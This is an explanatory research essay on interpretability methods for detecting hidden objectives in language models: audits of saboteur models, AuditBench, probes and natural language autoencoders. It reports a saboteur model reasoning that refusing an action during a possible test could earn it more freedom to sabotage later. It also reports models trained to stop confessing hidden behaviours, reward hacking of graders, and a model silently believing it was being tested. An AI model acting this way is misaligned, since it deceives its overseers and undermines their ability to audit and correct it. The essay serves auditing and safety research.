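Delaying action towards a goal is harder to explain as a simple tendency. In a blind audit by Anthropic of three saboteur models and two benign ones, a saboteur refused to carry out an unauthorised release. Its reasoning included its goal of sabotage and the possibility that, if this was a test, refusing might win it more freedom to sabotage later. A thermostat can't leave a room cold today in order to heat it better tomorrow. However, the saboteur could already state its objective in words, so this case doesn't show how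 a model would store an objective that emerged by itself.

For each behaviour, *AuditBench* trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. The models trained on documents confessed more readily and were easier to audit, as we would expect if reading about a behaviour leaves a clearer description of it in the model. But the models trained on demonstrations also often confessed until further training taught them not to, so demonstrations may leave a description too.

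Probe results so far fit both hypotheses. The feature in the replication was active when the model was exploiting a bias, which fits a standing correction, but also on documents about the biases, which fits a stored description. Højmark and colleagues cite a stronger result from Anthropic, in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was therefore using information about its grader, but this doesn't show that it also represented the aim of pleasing the grader.

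The most direct attempt to read a model's objective uses a *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method trains two copies of the language model, one to turn internal activity into text and the other to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward text that is true or easy to understand. Even so, AI investigators with this tool outperformed those without it in an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. The tool also revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

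Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later reduced the number of false claims in the tool's text. They also found that the tool improved on all their tests early in training, but that prolonged training could make it worse at some kinds of auditing.

A tool of this kind can only answer in words, so its output is hard to use as evidence for a stored description. If a network merely tended to correct answers that a grader would score poorly, the tool might still write that the model wants a high score. That could be a fair summary of the tendency, just as an observer can attribute beliefs to a thermostat, even if no part of the network contained the description. The tool might also fail to mention the objective when the network had nothing to correct.

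In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic needs such tools anyway. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on tools that translate activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If such a tool finds no hidden objective, that is weak evidence that there is none, and it would be weaker still if the objective were a standing correction.

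Editing a model's internals could provide better evidence than only reading them. If researchers found what looked like a stored description of an objective, they could change it to name a different objective and see whether the model pursued the new one across unrelated tasks. The model should do so if it relies on a stored description. If the edit changed only how the model responded to one kind of discrepancy, that would favour a standing correction.
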